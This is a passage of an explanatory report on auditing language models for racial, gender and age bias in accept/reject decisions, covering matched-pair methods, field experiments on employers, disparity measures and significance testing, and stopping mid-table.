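# Auditing language models' accept and reject decisions in hiring and moral dilemmas

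## What these audits are and where the method comes from

To audit a language model for discrimination, researchers ask it to decide about a person, ask again with only the person's race, gender, age or disability changed, and compare the answers. They repeat this over thousands of cases and calculate each group's acceptance rate, which is the share of cases in which the model decides in the person's favour. The gap between two groups is the difference between their acceptance rates, in percentage points.

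*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a typical hiring prompt. It gives the model the role of an HR manager screening an application, then lists the firm, title, location and date of a real job posting, followed by an invented candidate's name, education and work history. The model must answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen. The researchers then submit the same posting and profile again, replacing a distinctively white name with a distinctively Black one. The two versions form a matched pair, and the name is the cue that indicates the candidate's group. Because the researchers set the model to always give its most probable answer, they can attribute a changed answer to the changed name. They ran 24,024 such pairs through each of 14 models.

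*Moral Safety in LLMs* (Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov, 2026) uses the same method to test 14 models on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a teacher has seen a close friend, who is also a teacher, bullying students, and can stay silent or report it. The prompt lists four people by gender and race (say an Asian man, a Hispanic man, an Asian woman and a Hispanic woman) and asks the model to assume that one of them is the friend. Further prompts do the same for each of the other three. Silence is better for the friend, so choosing it counts as a decision in the friend's favour, although the human annotators mostly chose to report.

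### What the model is doing when it answers

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given a text, called a prompt, it assigns a probability to every word or word-piece that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A yes/no audit needs only the first word of the answer, and a researcher can record either that word or its probability. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, record the probability of "yes". This reveals differences that don't change the answer, such as a drop from 90% to 70% when the name in the prompt changes.

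A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and keep to certain norms, which is called post-training. The chat assistants the public uses are post-trained models.

Either stage can introduce bias. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, attributes some of it to skewed text in the first stage, which can teach a model assumptions about who is employable or creditworthy. In the second stage, the model takes on the annotators' norms of professionalism and risk. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, add that post-training is key to suppressing the often openly discriminatory output of models that haven't had it, but may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. An auditor therefore cannot safely guess which group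 a given model will favour before testing it.

### The experiments on human employers

The method is half a century older than language models. To study whether employers discriminate, economists had long used survey data to compare the wages and jobs of Black and white workers with similar skills. But employers see things about applicants that surveys don't record, so two workers who look alike to a researcher may look different to an employer. Some researchers addressed this by sending pairs of trained actors to interviews. Critics objected that no two actors are exactly alike, and that actors who know a study's purpose may behave in ways that produce the expected result.

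In a correspondence experiment, researchers use written applications instead of actors. They send employers invented applications that are alike except for a sign of the applicant's group, and count the replies. Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke published an early British example in 1970. Later authors most often cite Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, for which they sent 4,870 résumés to more than 1,300 employers in Boston and Chicago.

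The researchers answered newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs in 2001 and 2002. They normally sent four résumés to each employer, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively Black name. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are statistically distinctive but which many people did not read as Black.

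Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. A white name brought about 50% more callbacks, roughly the increase that eight more years of experience would have brought. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white names more, raising their callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79%, compared with an increase from 6.19% to 6.70% for applicants with Black names.

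Few individual employers showed any difference in callbacks between Black and white applicants. At 83% of the ads nobody got a callback, and at another 5% Black and white applicants got equal numbers. White applicants got more callbacks at 8.4% of the ads, and Black applicants got more at 3.5%. The average gap is the net difference between these last two groups of employers.

Bertrand and Mullainathan list several weak points of their design. It measures callbacks, not job offers or wages. Some employers may not have noticed the name or drawn any conclusion from it. The result applies to people with distinctively Black names, who are not the average Black applicant, and newspaper ads are only one way of finding work. Most of these reservations also apply to audits of language models, and the first is more serious there because a model's "yes" in a test is further from a job than a callback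 is.

The second benchmark is much larger. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters reported the results of 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent each job up to eight applications in pairs, with a distinctively Black name on one and a distinctively white name on the other. Employers contacted 25.1% of the white-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. The gap in favour of white names is 2.1 percentage points with the other résumé features held constant.

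| | Bertrand and Mullainathan | Kline and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4,870 | 83,643 |
| Employers | over 1,300 ads in two cities | 108 large companies, nationwide |
| Acceptance rate, white names | 9.65% | 25.1% |
| Acceptance rate, Black names | 6.45% | 23.0% |
| Gap, in favour of white names | 3.20 points | 2.1 points |

The two gaps are fairly close in percentage points but differ much more in proportion. Applicants with white names received 50% more callbacks in the first study and 9% more in the second. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may discriminate less. They also note that their applicants heard back far more often overall, which makes a gap of the same number of points proportionally smaller.

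The average gap in the 2022 study is 2.1 points, but some later papers give it as 1.6. Gao and colleagues use the lower figure and describe it as the gap within the same employer and occupation. The original paper does report a 1.6, in a regression that lets every other résumé feature count differently for Black and white applicants, but that is the gap for one baseline type of applicant (male, under 40, with no clubs, pronouns or associate degree listed). This may or may not be the source of the later figure. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names in GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and concluded that it exceeded the human gap, but it is practically equal to the correct figure.

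The 2022 study also shows that an audit can find no overall gap despite a good deal of discrimination in both directions. Men and women heard back equally often overall, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so the gender gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Racial gaps varied too, mostly because firms differed in how strongly they favoured white names. The most discriminatory fifth of firms accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

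### Carrying the method over to models

A model that gets each prompt in a fresh conversation has no memory of the last one, so researchers can show it exactly the same profile twice and make a valid comparison within each pair. Bertrand and Mullainathan could not send an employer the same résumé under two names without giving themselves away. Kline and colleagues waited a day or two between pairs for the same reason, and drew features such as sex and degree separately for each application. In both studies, the applicants were alike on average across thousands of random draws, but any two sent to the same employer could differ in several ways.

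*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023) used an early version of the method. It asked models whether a law professor should admit a student to a class, given the student's grades and test score, and changed only the student's race, between "Black" and "white". Tamkin and colleagues then extended the format to 70 kinds of decision, including job offers, mortgages, parole, organ transplants and whether to go on a date. They had a language model draft the questions, checked them by hand, and kept only those in which "yes" favours the person. Filling in nine ages, three genders and five races or ethnicities gave 9,450 prompts. They regard studies of real deployments as the gold standard and present their own as a complement. Partnerships with the organisations that use such systems are costly and raise privacy problems, and many of the uses do not exist yet.

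### What a matched pair can and cannot detect

US employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the matched pair bears on only one of them. Disparate treatment means that group membership itself changes the decision. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking procedure disproportionately excludes a group. According to guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, the federal agency that enforces these laws, such a procedure is unlawful unless it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. (An executive order has since addressed disparate impact, but it cannot change the statute, and SHRM's *What are disparate impact and disparate treatment?* points out that individuals can still sue.)

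Kline and colleagues give an example of each from 2019 EEOC lawsuits. The EEOC accused a retail chain of disparate treatment after staff at two of its shops told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales jobs. It accused a trucking firm of disparate impact over a physical abilities test that allegedly screened out women.

A matched pair detects disparate treatment. The two versions differ only in the name, so if the decision changes, the name caused the change. The test doesn't require a theory of motive, which is useful because it is hard to say what a motive would be in a language model.

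This kind of audit cannot detect disparate impact. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of a model that deletes every name and pronoun before it rates an application. Changing the name would not affect the rating, so the model would pass, but it could still mark down one group through other details in the file. When they removed names and pronouns from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, the differences in selection rates between groups barely changed. The models could still infer applicants' race and gender from what was left. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) show the same problem outside language models. They studied a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games, without using names or résumés, and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could assess.

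A difference in selection rates doesn't by itself show bias. If a model passes more white applicants than Black ones, the model could be biased, or the two groups in that pool could differ in experience. Comparing selection rates and swapping names can also give opposite results on the same applications, so finding no bias with one test doesn't mean the other will find none. When Gaebler and colleagues counted every rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 from GPT-3.5 as a pass, white applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic ones, though the estimates were imprecise. When they swapped the names on those applications, the model rated the versions with minority names somewhat higher.

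### Kinds of harm, and why dilemmas belong here

Fairness researchers also distinguish allocational from representational harms, a distinction that *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces to Solon Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Allocational harm is the unfair loss of an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a flat. Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed, as when an image search for "doctor" returns mostly men. One can contribute to the other, and *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) notes that representational harm often comes first and is damaging in itself.

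Accept/reject audits are meant to measure allocation, but they do so only indirectly, because nobody in the test gains or loses anything. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) emphasize the difference between a model's prediction and the decision someone makes with it. An employer with five interview slots takes the top five candidates, so whether a small difference in scores changes who gets an interview depends on how close candidates are to the cutoff. Across ten models and two allocation tasks, they found that common measures based on average gaps did not reliably capture who lost out.

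The same tools work for hiring prompts and moral dilemmas because both have the same form. Each describes a person and offers two options, one of which is better for that person, and the researcher can change the person's group while keeping everything else the same. The list that Tamkin and colleagues drew up doesn't clearly separate the two, since approving an organ transplant is both an administrative and a moral decision.

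Researchers can, at least in principle, check a hiring decision against an outside standard, such as whether the applicant has the required licence or how well they later did the job. In practice the standard is often weak, and Gaebler and colleagues concede that they could not establish how well their models' ratings matched real qualifications. A moral dilemma may have no such standard. Shafiei and colleagues had three people annotate their 100 dilemmas. Any two annotators agreed at least 94% of the time on which option was better for the person described, but only about two-thirds of the time on which option was right, even after reading the consequences. With two options, random choices would agree half the time.

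An audit does not require a right answer, because it only tests whether the model's answer stays the same when the group changes. A model that would report an Asian friend for bullying but shield a white one is treating them differently, whichever choice is correct. Without a standard for the right answer, however, a high acceptance rate can't be taken as good treatment. In 64 of the 100 dilemmas, the person described has behaved badly and the ethically right option is not the one that benefits them, so a model that favours one group more often may be excusing more of that group's bad behaviour.

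## How accept and reject decisions become a measure of disparity

An audit reduces thousands of model answers to a single figure, such as a gap of 2.12 points in favour of white names. To do this, researchers have to decide what counts as a yes, what to do with answers that are neither yes nor no, how to compare two acceptance rates, and how to tell a real difference from chance. These choices can change the size of a gap and sometimes its direction.

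### Getting a decision from the model

The simplest method is to ask the model for one word, as Gao and colleagues did, and have a program search the reply for the first "yes" or "no". This leaves little to interpret, but asking for one word also stops the model from writing out its reasoning before it answers, which an employer's own system might allow.

If the model answers in free text, a person or, often, another model has to classify the answers. Gaebler and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the classifier in a side check where models described an applicant's race and gender in their own words. A classifier that misreads answers about one group more often than answers about another will produce a gap that isn't in the answers themselves.

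Turning a rating into an accept or reject decision requires a cutoff. Gaebler and colleagues tried three cutoffs on the same set of 1-to-5 ratings. The groups' pass rates were nearly equal at a cutoff of 3, White applicants' were higher at 4, and Black and Hispanic applicants' were higher at 5. The estimates were imprecise, but such shifts can occur whenever two groups' scores have different distributions. Raghavan and Kim point out in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024) that a developer could choose a cutoff at which the pass rates match even though the underlying ranking strongly favours one group.

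Researchers can also record the probability of "yes" instead of the word. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the statistical advantage. The average over a test is noisy for two reasons: the test contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and the model's answer to each one is partly a random draw. Using the probability removes the second source of noise. Where a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the researcher can ask each question K times and average the answers. With n questions,

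variance of the average = (variance between questions + average variance within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

Miller calculates the effect of repeating yes/no questions whose probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reducing it further requires more questions. The noise can be large enough that one model's results differ between two tests by more than the published gap between two different models, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons.

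Many audits avoid random draws by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, to zero, so that the model always gives its most probable answer. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it rounds every probability to 0 or 1. If the probability of "yes" is spread evenly between one-third and 1, the average is 67%, but the acceptance rate at temperature zero is 75%. The rounding can shrink or exaggerate a gap. A name that lowers the probability from 90% to 70% on every application changes no decisions at temperature zero, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% turns every yes into a no. A zero-temperature audit therefore describes a system that runs at temperature zero well, but describes other systems less reliably. Even at temperature zero, the answers may vary between runs. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*,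 audited five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and two of the services they used added randomness that the researchers could not control.

### Answers that are not decisions

Some answers are refusals or nonsense, but these abstentions are often rare. Vohra and Ravikiran, for example, could not read 0.4% of replies after one retry. Abstentions can be more common in particular models. In the side check by Gaebler and colleagues, Claude 2 and two Mistral models sometimes refused or replied without naming any race or gender.

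Gao and colleagues exclude unreadable answers, which is harmless if abstentions are equally common in both groups and unrelated to what the model would otherwise have decided. Otherwise, excluding them can create or hide a gap between the groups. Suppose a model sees 1,000 applications from each of two groups and abstains only on applications from the second group.

| | First group | Second group, case 1 | Second group, case 2 |
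|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 600 | 600 | 540 |
| No | 400 | 300 | 360 |
| Abstention | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Acceptance rate, abstentions excluded | 60% | 66.7% | 60% |
| Acceptance rate, all applications | 60% | 60% | 54% |

In case 1, the model accepts 600 people from each group, yet excluding the abstentions produces a gap of 6.7 points in favour of the second group. In case 2, the model accepts 60 fewer people from the second group, and excluding the abstentions removes that difference.

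The better calculation depends on what happens to an unanswered application. It counts as a rejection if the software drops it, but as neither a rejection nor an acceptance if it goes to a person. A researcher who doesn't know which will happen can calculate the gap twice, counting every abstention first as a rejection and then as an acceptance. In case 2, the second group's acceptance rate then lies between 54% and 64%, so the gap could be anywhere from 6 points in favour of the first group to 4 points in favour of the second. Even if only 0.4% of all decisions are unknown, they can matter. If they all fell in one of two equally large groups, 0.8% of that group's decisions would be unknown, and several of the gaps that Gao and colleagues report are smaller than 0.8 points.

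Excluding answers also risks comparing the groups on different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran had a similar problem, though abstentions did not cause it. In a side test, they tried different prompt wordings on a subset of their applications, and the schedule accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96 out of 5, while the ones with white names had averaged 3.39. With one of the new wordings, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 standard deviations lower. When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the wording shrank to 0.01.

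### Four ways to compare two rates

Once every answer is a yes, a no or an abstention, the acceptance rates follow by division. Let a₁ be the acceptance rate of the more accepted group and a₂ that of the other, both as fractions, and suppose there are no abstentions, so that the rejection rates are 1 − a₁ and 1 − a₂. The common measures are:

- gap = 100 × (a₁ − a₂), in percentage points
- impact ratio = a₂ ÷ a₁
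- log ratio = ln(a₂ ÷ a₁), the natural logarithm of the impact ratio
- ratio of rejection rates = (1 − a₂) ÷ (1 − a₁)

Different measures of disparity can give very different impressions of the same gap. In two invented audits of 1,000 matched pairs each, the first model accepts most applicants and the second accepts few.

| | Lenient model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptances, first group | 900 | 100 |
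| Acceptances, second group | 880 | 80 |
| Gap, in favour of the first group | 2 points | 2 points |
| Impact ratio | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Log ratio | −0.02 | −0.22 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 1.20 | 1.02 |

In both audits, the model accepts 20 more people per 1,000 from the first group than from the second. The same gap is a larger proportion of a small rate than of a large one. The strict model accepts few people, so the gap is a fifth of the first group's acceptance rate, and the impact ratio is 0.8. The lenient model accepts most people, so the impact ratio is close to 1, but members of the second group are 20% more likely to be rejected.

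The two large field experiments on employers show the same effect. The impact ratio is 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan and 0.92 in Kline and colleagues, but the ratios of rejection rates are almost equal, at 1.04 and 1.03.

The right measure depends on the purpose. The gap shows how many people a disparity affects. The impact ratio suits decisions that few people pass, and the ratio of rejection rates suits decisions that nearly everyone passes. The log ratio is mainly useful for averaging. Ratios of 0.5 in one model and 2 in another are equal disparities in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25. Their logarithms, −0.69 and +0.69, average to zero. Readers can calculate any of these measures if a study reports both acceptance rates, but not if it reports only a ratio.

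### The four-fifths rule as a calculation

The best-known use of the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which the EEOC (2024) publishes in guidelines dating from 1978. Federal enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths as such evidence. The strict model above has a ratio of exactly 0.80, and one fewer acceptance in the second group would put it below the threshold.

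Because the four-fifths rule uses a ratio, the gap it allows between groups depends on how high acceptance rates are. If the most accepted group has a rate of 90%, another group's rate can be as low as 72%, a gap of 18 points. If the highest rate is 10%, the largest allowed gap is 2 points. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants with another that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer fails with a ratio of 0.75, while the second passes with a ratio of 0.81, although its gap is 34 times as large. They doubt that the first employer, whose procedure affects far fewer Black applicants, is the more serious threat to equal opportunity.

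The ratio also does not reflect sample size. In another of their examples, one firm hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, and a second hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both ratios are 0.67, but if the small firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have flagged it for disadvantaging men. Under the guidelines, large differences based on small numbers may not count as adverse impact, and smaller differences may if they are significant both statistically and in practice. Bommasani and colleagues therefore classed a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

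The rule was never a legal definition of discrimination, and its official standing is now weak. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November rescinding the interpretive parts of the guidelines.

### Testing the difference with discordant pairs

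A significance test estimates how easily a gap could have arisen by chance. The result is usually a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if group membership made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

For two separate sets of applicants, the usual test divides the difference in rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance. With n₁ and n₂ applicants and an overall acceptance rate of a,

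z = (a₁ − a₂) ÷ √[a(1 − a)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

A z above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Bommasani and colleagues use this test because their applicants are real and not paired. For the lenient model, with 900 and 880 acceptances out of 1,000, z is about 1.4 and the p-value is about 0.15, so the gap is not significant.

That test leaves out the pairing. The 1,000 pairs can be sorted by both answers:

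| | Second version accepted | Second version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First version accepted | 865 | 35 |
| First version rejected | 15 | 85 |

The model gave both versions the same answer in 950 of the 1,000 pairs. These pairs add equally to both groups' totals, so they don't affect the gap. The gap comes entirely from the 50 discordant pairs, which split 35 to 15. That is a difference of 20 out of 1,000, or 2 percentage points. If the name made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test is therefore whether a fair coin could plausibly give 35 heads and 15 tails.

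McNemar's test does this. With b discordant pairs in one direction and c in the other, the version that Gao and colleagues use is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here the statistic is 19² ÷ 50 = 7.22, with a p-value of about 0.007. The difference between 900 and 880 acceptances, which was consistent with chance in the unpaired test, is clearly significant in this one.

The unpaired test misses the gap because it allows for random differences between applicants, which the paired design has removed. Suppose the model's two answers in a pair were unrelated, as they would be for two different applicants. With the same acceptance rates, about 108 pairs would then be discordant in one direction and 88 in the other. The difference is still 20, but among 196 discordant pairs it could plausibly be due to chance. Without the "− 1", McNemar's formula gives 2.04, and its square root, 1.43, is practically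 the same as the unpaired z. The more closely a model's answers agree within pairs, the more an audit gains from a paired test. For the lenient model, pairing narrows the 95% confidence interval for the gap (the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data) from between −0.7 and 4.7 points to between 0.6 and 3.4.

The "− 1" in the formula is a continuity correction, meant to help when the numbers are small. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm about 5% of the time. The corrected version averaged 1.9% and the uncorrected one 4.3%, so the correction makes the test too strict and real differences easier to miss. They recommend against it, and suggest the uncorrected test or a "mid-p" version based on exact coin-toss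 probabilities. In the invented audit, both of these give a p-value of about 0.005. The choice hardly matters in an audit as large as that of Gao and colleagues, where GPT-3.5-turbo had 953 discordant pairs in favour of white names and 443 in favour of Black names. The statistic there is about 186 with or without the correction.

The number of discordant pairs is worth reporting alongside the gap, because a model that changed its answer in half of all pairs, equally often in each direction, would have no gap even though the name affected many individual outcomes. Among the models released since 2024 that Gao and colleagues tested, the share of discordant pairs ranges from 2.3% for Gemma-4-31B to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. At temperature zero, these changes are mostly due to the particular names. At higher temperatures, many are random, because a model that answers yes half the time will often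 give two different answers to the same text.

### Reused postings and names

These tests assume that the pairs are independent. In most audits they aren't, because writing applications takes work, so researchers reuse them. Gao and colleagues drew four pairs for each job posting, and Gaebler and colleagues made eight versions of each real application. If a posting for a warehouse job makes a model more sensitive to names, it probably does so in all four pairs.

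Suppose the 1,000 invented pairs came from 250 postings, and the four pairs within each posting always had the same result. The audit would then have only 250 independent observations, so the standard error would double from 0.7 to 1.4 points, and the 2-point gap would no longer be significant. In real data, results within a posting are usually only partly similar. A clustered standard error measures that similarity and adjusts for it. When Miller compared clustered with ordinary standard errors on three general tests of language models, the clustered ones were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

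A bootstrap is another way to handle the problem. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their 6,006, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap using all the pairs from the drawn postings. They did this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of results. Their main conclusions did not change.

Names repeat too, and clustering by posting doesn't account for that. With only five names per group, one unusual name can shift the group's average. Adding thousands of postings makes the estimate for those five names more precise but doesn't show whether it holds for other names. Vohra and Ravikiran used five name pairs for each combination of race and gender. They included the name as a separate source of variation in their statistical model, then repeated the analysis 40 times, leaving out a different name pair each time. None of their main estimates moved by more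 than 0.02 standard deviations. They also had only 12 base profiles in each domain, and did the same check for those.

### Many tests at once

At the 5% significance level, one test in twenty gives a significant result when no gap exists. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models for a racial gap. If none of the models had one and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 51%.

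The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05 ÷ 14, or about 0.0036. With this correction, the gaps in favour of Black names are no longer significant for two of the models, Grok-4.1-fast (p = 0.019) and Gemini-2.5-flash (p = 0.041). The correction reduces the chance of even one false alarm but increases the chance of missing real gaps.

The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a study declares significant. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 ÷ m, the second with 2 × 0.05 ÷ m and so on, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Vohra and Ravikiran applied this procedure to 36 planned comparisons and found none significant. Bommasani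 and colleagues found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions before the correction and 10.6% after it. They add that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because the EEOC can choose which employers to investigate.

Corrections for multiple testing work only if they count every test that was run. A researcher who tries five cutoffs with each of three prompts and reports only the most striking result has still run fifteen tests. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore chose one main test before collecting any data and treated everything else as secondary.

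### What a result without a gap can show

A non-significant result may mean that a model treats two groups alike, or that the audit was too small to detect a difference. The minimum detectable effect helps to distinguish the two. It is the smallest true gap that a study would find significant 80% of the time, by convention, and is about 2.8 times the standard error. For the 1,000 invented pairs, the minimum detectable effect is 2.0 points with the paired test and 3.9 with the unpaired test, so even the paired test would miss a true 2-point gap about one time in five.

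The number of pairs needed rises steeply as gaps get smaller. It is roughly 7.8 × d ÷ g², where d is the share of discordant pairs and g is the gap, both as fractions. With 5% of pairs discordant, about 1,000 pairs are enough to detect a gap of 2 percentage points, but a gap of half a point requires nearly 16,000. Studies of a few hundred pairs therefore reveal little about gaps the size of the one Kline and colleagues found among employers, unless the model rarely changes its answer. The overall acceptance rate also matters. Raghavan and Kim note that, in unpaired comparisons, it takes less data to distinguish rates of 0.1% and 5.1% than rates of 50% and 55%, because results vary most when the rate is near one half.

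Planting a disparity of known size shows whether an audit can detect one in practice. An equivalence test can establish that a particular gap is small, which neither a planted disparity nor the minimum detectable effect can do. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest gap that would count as negligible, then tests whether the data rule out a larger gap in either direction. In the usual version, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie inside the margin.

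Suppose the margin is 1 point, and two audits both find no significant gap. The first has 200 pairs, of which 5 are discordant in each direction. Its gap is zero, but its 90% interval runs from −2.6 to 2.6 points, so the true gap could still exceed the margin. The second has 24,000 pairs, with 610 discordant in one direction and 590 in the other. Its gap is 0.08 points, and its 90% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.32. Only the second audit is evidence that the model treats the groups nearly alike, because its whole interval is well inside the margin.

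Vohra and Ravikiran used such tests to check whether the disparities Martin Lukk found in an earlier audit of charitable aid also appear in hiring. For a task that involved ranking four applicants, they set the margin at 0.067 rank positions, the largest ranking disparity in Lukk's study. With 150 sets of applicants, the 95% interval for the difference between Black and white names ran from −0.09 to +0.13 positions, too wide to exclude a disparity of that size. After adding 600 sets, they could rule out any difference above 0.052 positions. They decided to add these sets after seeing the first estimate, as they disclose, so the result is somewhat weaker than one from a fully planned test. They did not extend the ranking test in lending and triage, so a disparity as large as Lukk's remains possible there.

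A gap can also be different from zero and still fall inside the margin. When the same models rated hiring applications one at a time, those with Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. The interval just excludes zero, although the result was not significant after correction for the 36 comparisons. The equivalence test ruled out an advantage of more than 0.084 points, which is inside the margin of 0.090. Very large audits will often produce results like this, because with enough data almost any difference becomes significant. How much such a result means depends on the margin, and Vohra and Ravikiran based theirs on the size of an earlier finding. A margin based on how large a gap must be before applicants miss out on jobs could be wider or much narrower.

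## Hiring experiments that judge one applicant at a time

In the simplest kind of hiring audit, the model decides on or scores one application at a time, without information about the other applicants. Seven studies published between December 2023 and November 2026 used this design, and their results differ on which race and gender the models favour. Four of them tested models from 2023 and early 2024. Developers have since replaced those models, so the figures are out of date, but the four studies still show which applicants a model's preferences are most likely to affect.

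### Claude 2.0 and the log-odds score

Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, on their 70 decisions, two of which are job offers. In one prompt, the model must decide whether a firm should hire a junior accountant who has glowing references but would need a lot of training. Some prompts stated the applicant's race and gender outright, while others implied them with a name such as Jalen Washington. Both kinds of prompt gave the applicant's age as a number.

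They measured the result in log odds. They first divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", which removes any other words the model might have produced. If p is the result, then

log odds = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

A group's discrimination score is the difference between its average log odds of a "yes" and those of a 60-year-old white man. A positive score means that the model favours the group. A score of +1.0 multiplies the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7, which raises a 50% probability to 73%, but a 95% probability only to 98%. The researchers chose this scale because when a model's answer is nearly always "yes", a preference can make only a small difference in percentage points. However, the score alone isn't enough to tell how many decisions would change.

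Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all the non-white groups over the white male baseline, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial effects were much smaller when the only cue was a name, and the effect for Black names was no longer statistically significant. Rewriting the prompts changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Emotional wording ("I really just want to make the right call here") made the effects larger, and a formal bulleted list made them smaller.

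Instructions in the prompt removed most of the difference. When the researchers told the model that discrimination was illegal, or that it should ignore the demographic details, the average score fell to about 0.15, and the new decisions still correlated at about 92% with the old ones. A score of 0.15 is a small difference, nearly 4 percentage points for an applicant with a 50% chance of a "yes".

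### Real applications for teaching jobs

Gaebler and colleagues used more realistic material than a paragraph about an invented accountant. They requested 1,373 applications for teaching jobs from a Texas school district and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. Each prompt contained the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. The model had to write a summary, score the applicant on experience, professionalism and fit, and give the overall rating from 1 to 5.

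The researchers tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They changed names, pronouns and other signs of race and gender throughout each file, then asked the models to identify the applicant's group. In most cases, the models identified the intended group more than 90% of the time, so they could recognize these signs. Across the eight models, women received moderately higher ratings than men. Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants generally received moderately higher ratings than white applicants, with smaller differences in Mistral's models.

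One possible explanation was that the models rated applicants for their fit with the district's unusually diverse pupils. But when the researchers reran the test on GPT-3.5 with a mostly white district in West Virginia, the results were similar. The pattern also held when they reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow the EEOC's anti-discrimination guidelines.

### Two million emails

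Haozhe An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, removed nearly everything from the application except the name. They asked models to write an email telling an applicant the outcome but didn't specify it, so the model had to choose. They used 300 first names, 50 for each combination of two genders and three groups (white, Black and Hispanic). The prompts varied the occupation (40 jobs, plus a version that named none), the description of the applicant's qualifications (four versions) and the wording (five versions).

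Five models wrote more than two million emails. The researchers trained a simple classifier on 1,200 hand-labelled emails with the names removed, then used it to sort the models' emails into acceptances and rejections.

The overall gap between the most and least accepted groups was small, ranging from 1.6 points in Llama2-70b to 3.8 points in GPT-3.5. The paper's figures show Hispanic men as the least accepted group in only three of the five models, although the paper describes this result as uniform. Averaging the published rates for the three models that covered every job puts Black women first at 47.0%, followed by white men at 46.6%, with Hispanic men last at 44.2%. The abstract instead names white men as the most accepted group.

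### Gaps concentrate among borderline candidates

The overall averages hide large differences between strong and weak candidates. The table shows the average acceptance rate for each applicant description and, in brackets, the gap in percentage points between the most and least accepted of the six groups.

| Description in the prompt | Mistral-7b | Llama2-7b | Llama2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly qualified | 98.6% (0.8) | 77.9% (2.5) | 60.9% (4.3) |
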